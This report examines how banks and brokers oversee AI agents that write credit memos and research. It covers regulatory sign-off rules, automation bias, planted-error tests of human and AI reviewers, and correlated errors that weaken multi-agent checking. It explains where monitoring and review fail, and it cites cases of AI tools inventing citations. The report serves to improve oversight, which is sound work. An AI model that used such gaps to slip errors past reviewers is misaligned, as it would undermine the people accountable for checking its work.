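Even without binding rules, a bank should expect to explain how it controls its agents. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three leading US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI. Its unnamed sources said the regulators were asking, among other things, whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

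### Who must approve and certify investment research

Brokers that publish research face stricter requirements than a bank writing an internal credit memo. FINRA applies its existing rules to AI, including Rule 3110, which requires each firm to have a reasonably designed system of supervision that suits its business. If a firm uses AI in that supervision, such as an agent that checks research before publication, its procedures may need to address how accurate and reliable the AI is.

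FINRA also suggests that firms consider where a person should oversee an agent, how to track its decisions and how to restrict its actions. Firms may also want to store prompts and outputs and record which model version they used. These measures are suggestions, but firms are required to supervise.

Ruppert observes that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may be less predictable than ordinary supervision is designed for. A supervisor might expect an experienced analyst to know that debt and earnings must cover matching dates. With an agent, the firm needs to write that requirement down and check that the agent followed it.

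Some research also needs approval before publication. Under FINRA Rule 2210, a qualified principal must approve material before a firm sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Research reports can instead be approved by a supervisory analyst, a registered person whose qualifying exam covers both the rules and securities analysis. When material goes only to institutional investors, a firm can set review procedures that don't require advance approval of every item.

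Under the SEC's Regulation Analyst Certification, the analyst responsible for the research has a separate duty to certify in each report that the views in it accurately reflect their personal views about the securities and companies it covers. The analyst must also certify that no part of their pay is related to those views, or disclose the connection. The SEC adopted the regulation in 2003, after investigations found that analysts had publicly recommended shares they criticised in private.

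An AI agent can't give this certification, because the regulation defines a research analyst as a natural person who is primarily responsible for preparing the report's content. The regulation doesn't address cases where agents prepare most of that content. An analyst who directs the agents, examines the evidence and comes to agree with the conclusions can reasonably certify them as personal views. Skimming a finished report gives a much weaker basis for certification, especially if the report includes opinions the analyst has never considered.

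The certification covers all the views in a report, not just the recommendation to buy or sell. If one agent writes that a company's managers are competent and another that its main product will soon be obsolete, the analyst needs to agree with both statements. A firm could make this easier by marking every opinion in the draft and asking the analyst to accept, rewrite or delete each one.

An analyst can honestly certify a report that contains factual errors. Suppose a published report used the 6.0 ratio from the credit memo, and the analyst sincerely concluded that the company's debt was manageable. The certification would be true because it accurately described the analyst's view, but that view would be based on a wrong figure. To prevent such errors, the firm needs the tie-out and reconciliation as well as the signature.

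These research rules don't cover the actual credit memo, because the lender uses it internally to decide on a loan and doesn't publish it as advice about a security.

### The EU and UK approaches

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

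These rules cover only some financial uses. The Act classes AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except when its purpose is to detect fraud. AI that assesses risk and sets prices for individuals' life and health insurance is also high-risk. The list doesn't include equity research or analysis of the $20 million loan to a manufacturing company. But if the company's owner personally guaranteed the loan and the agents assessed whether the owner could pay, that part of the work could be high-risk.

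The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 14 requires that the person overseeing the system be able to reject its output, but it doesn't require a signature on every credit decision.

The United Kingdom puts more emphasis on who is responsible for each area of a firm's business. Under its Senior Managers Regime, regulators can hold a named manager to account if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. For an AI credit system, those steps might include testing the agents, giving analysts enough time to review memos and stopping the system after repeated errors, but the manager doesn't have to read every memo.

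Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, similarly suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a person approve the AI's work.

### The dispute over mandatory sign-off

Supporters of mandatory sign-off want someone to be clearly responsible before anyone relies on the work. A person whose name is on a memo has a reason to read it carefully and refuse to release it if something is wrong. Clients, courts and regulators also know whom to question afterwards. Without a signature, a lender might blame the software company, which might blame the lender's instructions, and each employee might assume someone else had checked the result.

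Responsibility for AI-written financial analysis is becoming a more practical concern as AI disputes reach the courts. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, and that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. The count includes lawsuits of all kinds, so it doesn't show how often financial analysis causes them, but the finding suggests that firms need to settle who is responsible before a loss happens.

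Opponents argue that a signature can assign blame without making errors easier to find. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that having an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable. They say companies tell users to check AI's work but give them almost none of the tools they need to do it, and that extended use of AI can weaken the skills that checking requires. Theirs is a position paper and doesn't measure how many errors financial reviewers miss.

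An analyst with ten minutes to approve a memo containing 200 figures has three seconds for each one and no time to consider what is missing. If the memo is wrong, the analyst's signature protects the firm's managers more than it protects the borrower or the lender's money. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

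A signature also reveals little unless the signer describes the review. The OCC notes in its framework that AI helped prepare the document and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. The note doesn't name that person or describe what they checked. That may be enough for general guidance, but a credit committee would need to know whether the analyst had reconciled the figures or only read the text.

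Making a senior manager responsible avoids some of these problems, because a manager can change the system and give reviewers more time. But if the manager took reasonable steps and the analyst had no real chance to find the error, there may be no individual to hold responsible. The firm should still bear the loss, since it chose to use the system and benefited from it.

In the strongest arrangement, the analyst signs for specific checks on a specific version, and a senior manager signs for the conditions under which the analyst worked. A regulator that requires the analyst's signature should also require that the analyst have access to the sources, enough time, relevant expertise and the power to refuse to sign. How much protection this gives depends on how many errors reviewers find under those conditions.

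Blame for the error in the credit memo should depend on what the lender gave the analyst. If the analyst received only the finished text, they couldn't have discovered that the EBITDA figure was for the year to June, so the manager who designed the review should answer for the error. If the analyst had a tie-out table showing June beside December and enough time to read it, the analyst should answer for signing.

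## How often do human reviewers catch the errors?

Expert reviewers usually miss most of the serious errors in a research paper, even when a person wrote it. People also tend to accept wrong answers from AI that they might have rejected from a colleague. No published experiment in finance appears to have counted how many errors reviewers find in AI-written analysis, so a lender has to rely on evidence from other fields or test its own analysts.

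### Errors in work written by people

The best measurements come from medical journals, which ask outside experts to review papers before publication. Researchers can plant errors in a paper and count how many the reviewers report. In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues sent a fictitious drug trial with ten major errors to reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who replied found about a third of these errors, and 68 per cent missed that the results didn't support the conclusions.

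*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. Each reviewer received three papers containing nine major errors apiece. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. For each paper, more than 60 per cent of the reviewers who recommended rejection spotted a bias in how the study it described assigned patients to treatments, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of the others. Some difference is to be expected, because finding a serious error is a reason to reject a paper, but this also means that a reviewer's approval may only show that the reviewer missed the problem.

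Training had little lasting effect. According to a summary of the *BMJ* trial by ASAPbio, a group that works on scientific publishing, trained reviewers found significantly more major errors than untrained ones at first, but the advantage had disappeared six months later. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training didn't improve their reports, although the results varied widely.

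These reviewers had only the finished paper, like an analyst who receives a credit memo without the filings. An analyst who can check the figures against the filings should find more of the wrong ones, so a detection rate of one-third won't necessarily hold for other kinds of review.

Experience doing the work also seems to help reviewers catch errors. Carrasco (2016) found that junior auditors who had prepared basic audit work later identified more planted mechanical errors than auditors who had only reviewed it. If agents take over preparing financial models, new analysts may have fewer chances to learn what a faulty one looks like.

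### Why better systems can get less scrutiny

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. An analyst who accepts the credit memo's debt ratio of 6.0 makes an error of commission. If the analyst overlooks falling earnings because a checking agent didn't flag them, that is an error of omission.

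The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

Automation bias can get worse as systems improve, partly because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. An analyst who has approved 50 correct memos in a row has a similar reason to expect no errors in the next one.

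Checking also becomes less rewarding. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a worker who can accept a machine's answer or spend effort worth C to find the right one. A correct decision is worth 1. In a simplified version, the worker checks only if the machine's chance of being wrong is greater than C.

Suppose C is 0.1. If the machine is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the worker checks everything and makes no mistakes. If the machine's error rate falls to 5 per cent, the worker stops checking and 5 per cent of the decisions are wrong. The better machine leads to worse decisions, although a perfect one would not. The model exaggerates the effect by assuming that a check always finds the error.

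The worker in this example is acting sensibly, given how a mistake would affect them. A credit analyst has to put in the extra hour of checking, but the lender bears most of the loss on a bad $20 million loan. The analyst may therefore stop checking while errors are still common enough for the lender to want every memo checked.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications on the applicant's mathematical ability. He knew the right answers from the applicants' test scores. He gave some recruiters an AI that was right about 85 per cent of the time and others one that was right about 75 per cent of the time, and told them which they had. Those with the better AI made less accurate decisions. They spent less time on each application and more often simply accepted the AI's recommendation. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

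In June, Crosman (2026) reported in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders also feared bored employees would miss the mistakes of models that are usually right.

### Experiments with wrong AI answers

In one of the best-known experiments, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task that looked like ordinary work but that the AI handled badly. The consultants had to decide which of a company's brands deserved investment, and the answer depended on details in interview notes as well as on a spreadsheet. About 84 per cent of those without AI got the right answer. Those with AI were faster but 19 percentage points less likely to be right (Lijo, 2026, *Counting the Bandages*).

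The consultants may have trusted the AI too much. But Lijo points out that little depended on their answers, so even someone who knew how often the AI was wrong might have decided that careful checking wasn't worth the time. An experiment that varied the stakes could distinguish between these explanations.

A randomised trial tested the effect of wrong advice more directly. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

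The doctors who received some wrong advice scored 73.3 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those whose advice was all correct. After statistical adjustment, the difference averaged 14 percentage points over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had correct advice, the difference on the other three was about 28 points.

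The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than from being harmed by bad advice.

Another experiment showed how strongly people can follow a system they have come to trust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

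| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers chose the suggestions and their error rate, so the figures don't predict how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

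Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment on whether people treat an AI's mistake differently from a person's. Researchers showed more than 1,300 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a wrong grade, telling some that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had. Both groups corrected overly generous grades about equally often, but teachers were significantly less likely to correct an overly harsh grade when they thought it came from an AI. Younger teachers and those confident with technology were among the most likely to leave it unchanged.

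This is good evidence that the AI label had an effect, because the work and the grade were otherwise the same. If credit analysts behave similarly, they might be especially likely to accept an AI-written memo that overstates a borrower's risk, as the currency error did.

Automation bias isn't universal, however. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found it in nine studies but not in four others. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work. Three of the nine did too, and their bias was much weaker. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the decision. A credit analyst with relevant experience and enough time may therefore do better than many laboratory results suggest, although the radiologists show that expertise isn't always enough.

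### What is known about financial reviewers

The closest evidence in finance comes from loan officers, who can improve decisions when they disagree with an algorithm selectively. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The joint decisions were better than those either made alone.

In Arizona State University's interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate. People improved decisions by correcting its mistakes in a small number of cases, but too much disagreement made decisions worse. When the evaluators could see the main factors behind a recommendation, they chose better cases to override, though they didn't override it much more often. They were especially likely to disagree when those factors seemed to contradict each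 other. The corrections mainly helped qualified borrowers whom the algorithm would have rejected.

An analyst might similarly notice if a memo called a borrower safe but listed several serious risks. The period mismatch in the credit memo doesn't create that kind of contradiction, because every part of the memo uses the same wrong ratio.

Two other studies suggest that human involvement can be useful, or at least harmless. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that loan officers at an online lender added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when decisions used more soft information (knowledge that is hard to express in numbers). *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment at a large European savings bank, found that giving a banker the final say didn't reduce the quality of AI investment advice.

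All three studies concern recommendations or advice, and none planted errors in a long report to see whether a reviewer would find them. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose experiments in which auditors either estimate loan losses themselves or have generative AI do it. The experiments would test whether using AI makes auditors less motivated and worsens their judgment on a later task, not whether they can catch the AI's mistakes.

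Auditors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore correct AI advice. Gies Business (2026), the University of Illinois business school, describes research in which auditors who felt their AI skills were inadequate gave too little weight to good advice based on AI-generated content. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that auditors were less likely to investigate warnings from data tests they hadn't helped develop. A lender that adds a checking agent therefore needs to measure both how often the agent's warnings are correct and how often analysts act on them.

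Surveys suggest that errors get past reviewers in finance, but they don't show how often. According to Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, 26 per cent of executives in finance, audit and sustainability said internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company. This figure is the share of executives who reported such errors, not the share of errors that reviewers missed. In the same survey, 84 per cent were confident in the accuracy of AI output in an annual report even without human review. Workiva, which conducted the survey, sells financial reporting software.

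### When output grows faster than review

Agents can produce work faster than people can read it. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) estimate in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that they would need months to fully review what their agents produced within weeks. In a McKinsey survey cited in Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI*, only 27 per cent of respondents at organisations using generative AI said that employees reviewed all of its output before use.

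*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 software developers whose company had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later undid didn't rise.

That is reassuring about obvious failures, since a flood of broken code would probably have led to more reverts. But developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best solution. The revert rate is therefore the share of released changes that contain an error, multiplied by the share of those that are reverted. The invented figures below show how the rate can stay the same while review gets worse.

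| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes released | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Changes with an escaped error | 50 (5%) | 200 (10%) |
| Share of those errors that lead to a revert | 40% | 20% |
| Changes reverted | 20 | 40 |
| Revert rate | 2% | 2% |

In this example, the number of escaped errors quadruples but the revert rate stays the same. The share of escaped errors that leads to a revert could fall because developers have less time to notice problems, or because they fix faulty code with another change instead of undoing the first. Some errors may also cause no visible trouble until after the study ends. The revert rate could also stay the same because review remained thorough, so it can't show whether more errors escaped.

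The problem is harder for a lender because a bad loan may take years to default. A low default rate soon after the bank introduces agents would be very weak evidence of how good its reviews are. A second analyst could instead recheck a random sample of approved memos against the filings and count the remaining errors.

### Two cases in which outsiders found the errors

In July 2025, the Australian government published a report it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report examined a computer system that helps penalise jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their welfare payments. The report had passed through both Deloitte and the government department before publication.

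Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed that Deloitte's report attributed a book to a law professor he knew of. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. He then found about 20 errors, including references to works that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment, and alerted the media. That October, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte had agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected report that its team had used a generative AI model. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

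The court case, Lacey v. State Farm, was an insurance dispute in California. A lawyer at one firm used AI tools to prepare an outline for a brief and sent it to colleagues at a second firm, who put its contents into the brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. The lawyers made the same mistake that agents make at a handoff when each assumes another has checked the work.

Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the matter for the court, looked up the decisions cited in the brief because its arguments interested him, and found that two of them didn't exist. When he asked about these, the lawyers removed them and filed a new version that still contained at least six other errors. In his order of May 2025, Wilner found that about nine of the original 27 citations were wrong in some way, and he made the firms pay about $31,000 towards the other side's costs.

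Rudge recognised that a reference was implausible, and Wilner tried to read the sources. Neither needed special software, and a basic check of the references would have found the invented ones before release. Outsiders are less likely to scrutinise a credit memo because the lender keeps it private. Invented references are also unusually easy to prove wrong, so public cases probably under-represent errors such as mismatched reporting periods.

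### What helps reviewers find more errors

Some of the most relevant experimental evidence supports putting sources beside claims. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that gave citations to people reviewing debt-collection lawsuits. People with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, which implies an increase from about 88 to 94 per cent, and spent over 25 per cent less time on each requirement. They also made 62 per cent fewer errors when checking the balance of the debt. The comparison group had no assistant, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the citations alone.

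A source is more useful than an explanation that the analyst can't easily check. The research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can make people rely too heavily on AI, but that they reduce this when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task unaided. For the debt ratio, a link to the right line of each balance sheet and income statement would help more than a paragraph about why the borrower is safe.

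Asking people to form a judgment before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar methods on 199 people and found that the most effective methods were the least popular. The evidence comes mainly from short decisions, so it is less certain that these methods help with a long report. An analyst could still calculate the debt ratio from the accounts before opening the memo, which would expose the period mismatch if the analyst used matching dates.

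A warning about a particular answer can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgment of three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be small. Because the trial tested both aids together, it can't show which one helped.

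Evidence from scientific publishing supports the use of checklists. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers who used an online checklist tool were better than journals' usual review process at detecting missing or inadequate information in clinical trial reports. They had also received training, so the tool may not explain the whole difference. A checklist that requires the period, currency and legal entity for every figure should help catch similar omissions in a credit memo, but it would help less with poor professional judgment.

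The evidence for planting test errors is less direct. In visual search experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. A lender could apply this by adding known errors to some draft memos, telling analysts which ones they missed, and removing the planted errors before anyone uses the memos.

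Test errors would also let the lender measure how often its own analysts catch mistakes, a figure finance currently lacks. If analysts found 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate would be 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 36 to 81 per cent. A precise estimate would require more tests. The planted errors would also have to resemble those agents make, because analysts who find every misspelled company name may still miss a correct EBITDA figure from the wrong year.

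## What do agents catch in one another's work, and what do they miss?

Agents catch many errors in one another's code, calculations and records, but they are worse at noticing that something is missing. Different models also often miss the same errors, so a second checking agent protects a lender less than its own detection rate suggests. People tend to find different errors than agents do.

### Who caught what at a synchrotron

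The most detailed record of people and agents correcting each other comes from physics. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that used a synchrotron, a machine that produces very bright X-rays for studying materials. One scientist worked with a team of agents for more than 50 hours to map how nanoparticles pack together in thin films.

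An orchestrator took instructions from the scientist and assigned work to four specialist agents. One ran the instrument, one analysed the X-ray images, one chose where to measure next, and one wrote reports and drew live plots.

The researchers kept every message, and another model later searched them for corrections, meaning messages that showed an earlier claim or action to be wrong. For each correction, it traced who had introduced the error, who first caught it and who fixed it. It found 392 corrections, of which 59 to 68 per cent involved two or more participants, depending on the experiment.

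| Who caught the error | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever introduced it | 39% | 25% | 38% |
| The scientist, in others' work | 18% | 8% | 18% |
| The orchestrator, in others' work | 18% | 25% | 22% |
| A specialist agent, in others' work | 24% | 42% | 22% |
| Number of corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |

About 9 per cent of the errors had no identifiable source, and the table counts these as others' work.

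Agents caught most of the errors, including 19 of the 21 that the scientist introduced. The scientist had, for example, named the wrong data folder and given a value that was off by a factor of ten. The specialists' high share in the second experiment may be due more to the orchestrator than to their skill at checking. There, the orchestrator could hold only a fifth as much text as in the other two experiments, and the software condensed its history 21 times, compared with once or twice. The specialists then had to correct many of the orchestrator's statements about their own programs.

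The scientist often caught results that made no physical sense. In one case the measurements had drifted towards the wrong kind of structure, and in another an agent had fitted an orientation to data with no valid peak. Agents then usually found the cause in the code or the logs. The scientist reported only one fix in all three experiments.

One error in the third experiment shows why both kinds of check matter. The minimum distance between measurements was supposed to be 0.01 mm, and the orchestrator confirmed that setting. But the scientist saw in a live plot that the measured points were still 0.05 mm apart on a grid. The setting was correct but had no effect, and the agent that chose the measurements had to repair its program. A credit model can fail in the same way if its forecast never uses the cell for slower sales growth. An agent could confirm the number in the cell, while an analyst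 who changed it would see that the debt ratio didn't move.

The study covers one scientist, one site and one agent platform, and models assigned the labels. Two models from another developer rechecked every link in each correction; one confirmed 84 per cent of the corrections and the other 79 per cent. A person checked a sample of 21 and confirmed 18. If only the corrections that both models confirmed are counted, the share involving several participants barely changes, at 58 to 70 per cent.

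A more serious limit is that the record has no count of uncaught errors. If as many errors escaped as the team corrected, the scientist's 18 per cent of corrections would be only 9 per cent of all errors. The study therefore describes how the team shared corrections, but it can't give a detection rate for the scientist or the agents.

### Tests with planted errors

Researchers can measure how many errors AI reviewers catch by planting errors, as the medical journals did. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems. The best, a version of GPT-5.5, found 71, and the worst, a commercial tool, found 30. Together, the systems found 93.

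The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and had reported all their measures. Without those statements, a reader can't tell whether the researchers picked the results that suited them.

Litvak replaced a first set of errors that the models found too easily, so the score of 71 isn't a general detection rate. The score came with 512 comments, about 51 per paper. Some comments that matched no planted error may have identified real flaws in the original papers, but nobody checked, so the test doesn't show how much time a person would waste on false alarms.

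Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The papers were too recent for the models to have seen in training. They tested twelve systems, including their own, Skepthical, which is a team of agents that must open the cited papers and uses software to check calculations. The table compares Skepthical with the best single model, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions.

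| Type of planted error | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported source | 18% | 47% | 58% | 53% |
| Wrong or inconsistent number | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematical error | 76% | 74% | 91% | 78% |
| Other error, such as a contradiction | 73% | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| All types | 61% | 71% | 81% | 77% |

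Misreported sources were the hardest errors to find because the paper itself may contain no sign of them. Skepthical did much better on these in astrophysics, where it had to read the source. The coding tool Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers, but according to its traces, it never did. In machine learning, the models had apparently learned enough of the literature to spot many of these errors without opening the cited papers.

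A private borrower's accounts are more like the astrophysics papers, so a lender should require its checking agent to open the filing for every figure, not just give the agent access to the filings.

Tools helped most with errors that software could test. On the astrophysics papers, giving Claude Opus 4.7 the tools in Claude Code raised its detection of numerical errors by 12 percentage points and of mathematical errors by 16. Detailed instructions also helped Claude Code, which found 61 per cent of the astrophysics errors with them and 29 per cent with a one-sentence request and the same tools. It wrote no test programs when given the one-sentence request.

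For most systems, fewer than 10 per cent of warnings on papers without planted errors were clearly false. Warnings about mathematics were false much more often, at 30 per cent in astrophysics papers and 67 per cent in machine learning papers. Skepthical's own mathematics module made those judgements, which could bias them in Skepthical's favour. Models also decided which planted errors each system had found, and a person checked those decisions for only one paper.

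These planted errors were objective and confined to a specific place in the text. The test did not cover missing controls, weak experiments or other problems that depend on judgement, so we can learn little from it about the omissions that every system missed in Litvak's test.

### Models and experts on finance tasks

*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison in finance. It describes a team of agents that turns company filings and other public documents into test questions, each with a reference answer and scoring rules. Experts and two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, looked for problems in the same 50 finance tasks.

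| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a problem, according to the experts | 5 | 5 |
| Of these, found by the model | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 9 | 7 |
| Share of the model's warnings that were right | 36% | 42% |

Finding all five is encouraging, but the sample is so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval for each model's detection rate runs from about 48 to 100 per cent. Most false alarms came from models treating ordinary requirements or equivalent wording as unfair, or overlooking a limit the question had already set. The researchers recommend using the models as a first screen and having an expert check their warnings.

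The experts could have missed problems too. Across a larger set of 186 tasks, one expert flagged 14 and the other flagged five. A review of all the flagged tasks confirmed problems in 12, so the expert who flagged five had missed at least seven. Nine of the 12 problems concerned unfair scoring, so this is a weak test of whether models can find a wrong figure in a credit memo.

Another experiment in the same study is more useful to a lender, because it compares reading an analysis with redoing it. When VADE writes a task, a second agent works out the answer from the same evidence without seeing the first agent's analysis, and a third agent compares the two. The researchers took 133 defects that this process had exposed in finance and law. They gave the faulty analyses and the evidence to two agents in turn and told them to look for mistakes.

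The two inspecting agents correctly identified 57 per cent of the defects and missed 32 per cent entirely. In the remaining 11 per cent, they questioned the right item but misdescribed the problem. They found most numerical errors and most cases of missing evidence. They often missed a defect when the analysis was consistent but the evidence also supported another reasonable answer. Of the 42 defects they missed, 29 required a change to the main conclusion.

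The experiment included only defects that redoing the work had already found, so it can't show which defects inspection would catch but redoing would miss. The results still support having a checking agent calculate the debt ratio from the filings before it sees the memo.

### What people notice and agents overlook

*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) compared the problems that people and agents found in 72 data-analysis projects by statistics students at the University of Michigan. About five other students reviewed each project, and the course instructor checked their comments. Four versions of an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reviewed the same reports and code.

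On average, the agents raised only 32 to 36 per cent of the problems that people had raised, and most of the agents' major criticisms were ones people had not made. The agents were good at finding code that ran normally but calculated the wrong thing. In one project, the students thought they had added immigration to a disease model, but the program almost certainly kept running the old version. Agents also caught share-price data set up as if markets traded 365 days a year instead of about 252.

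People found 271 problems that all four agents missed. About 29 per cent of these concerned the argument, such as a conclusion that didn't follow from the evidence, and 28 per cent concerned the meaning of a statistical result. Presentation accounted for 22 per cent, ways to improve the model for 15 per cent, and knowledge of the subject or data for 6 per cent. In one case from the last group, a project used share prices that hadn't been adjusted for stock splits. A split lowers the price of each share without making the investor poorer, so the unadjusted prices would show a loss that never happened.

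Giving the agents specialist checklists changed which problems they found, but didn't significantly increase how much their findings overlapped with people's. The findings may differ partly because the agents could run the code, which the students typically didn't do, and were limited to 15 points per project. The researchers also verified only some of the agents' criticisms, so some of the new points may not be real errors.

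### Why a second checking agent helps less than expected

Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random mistakes would have matched a third of the time. On a second set of questions, the wrong answers of 349 models matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

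More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. This weakens checking, because a model is likely to approve a wrong answer it would have given itself. Models used as judges also overrated models less accurate than themselves.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a panel of such judges provides. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

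k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation (φ) of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8 per cent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the judges' errors were defensible readings. But three other sets of items gave similar results, between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes.

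The effect on a second check is easy to calculate. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each of two checkers accepts a false claim, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that the chance of both accepting it is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a lender's draft memos contain 1,000 wrong figures and each of two checking agents misses 10 per cent of them. The first agent leaves 100 errors. The table shows what the second agent's check adds.

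| Correlation between their errors | Caught by the second agent | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 90 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 67 | 33 |
| 0.39 | 55 | 45 |
| 1 (identical) | 0 | 100 |

Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between models' written judgements, and Kohli's average was close to 0.39. At 0.39, the second agent still removes more than half of the remaining errors, so it may be worth paying for. But the number of errors left is more than four times what the lender would expect if it assumed the agents' errors were independent.

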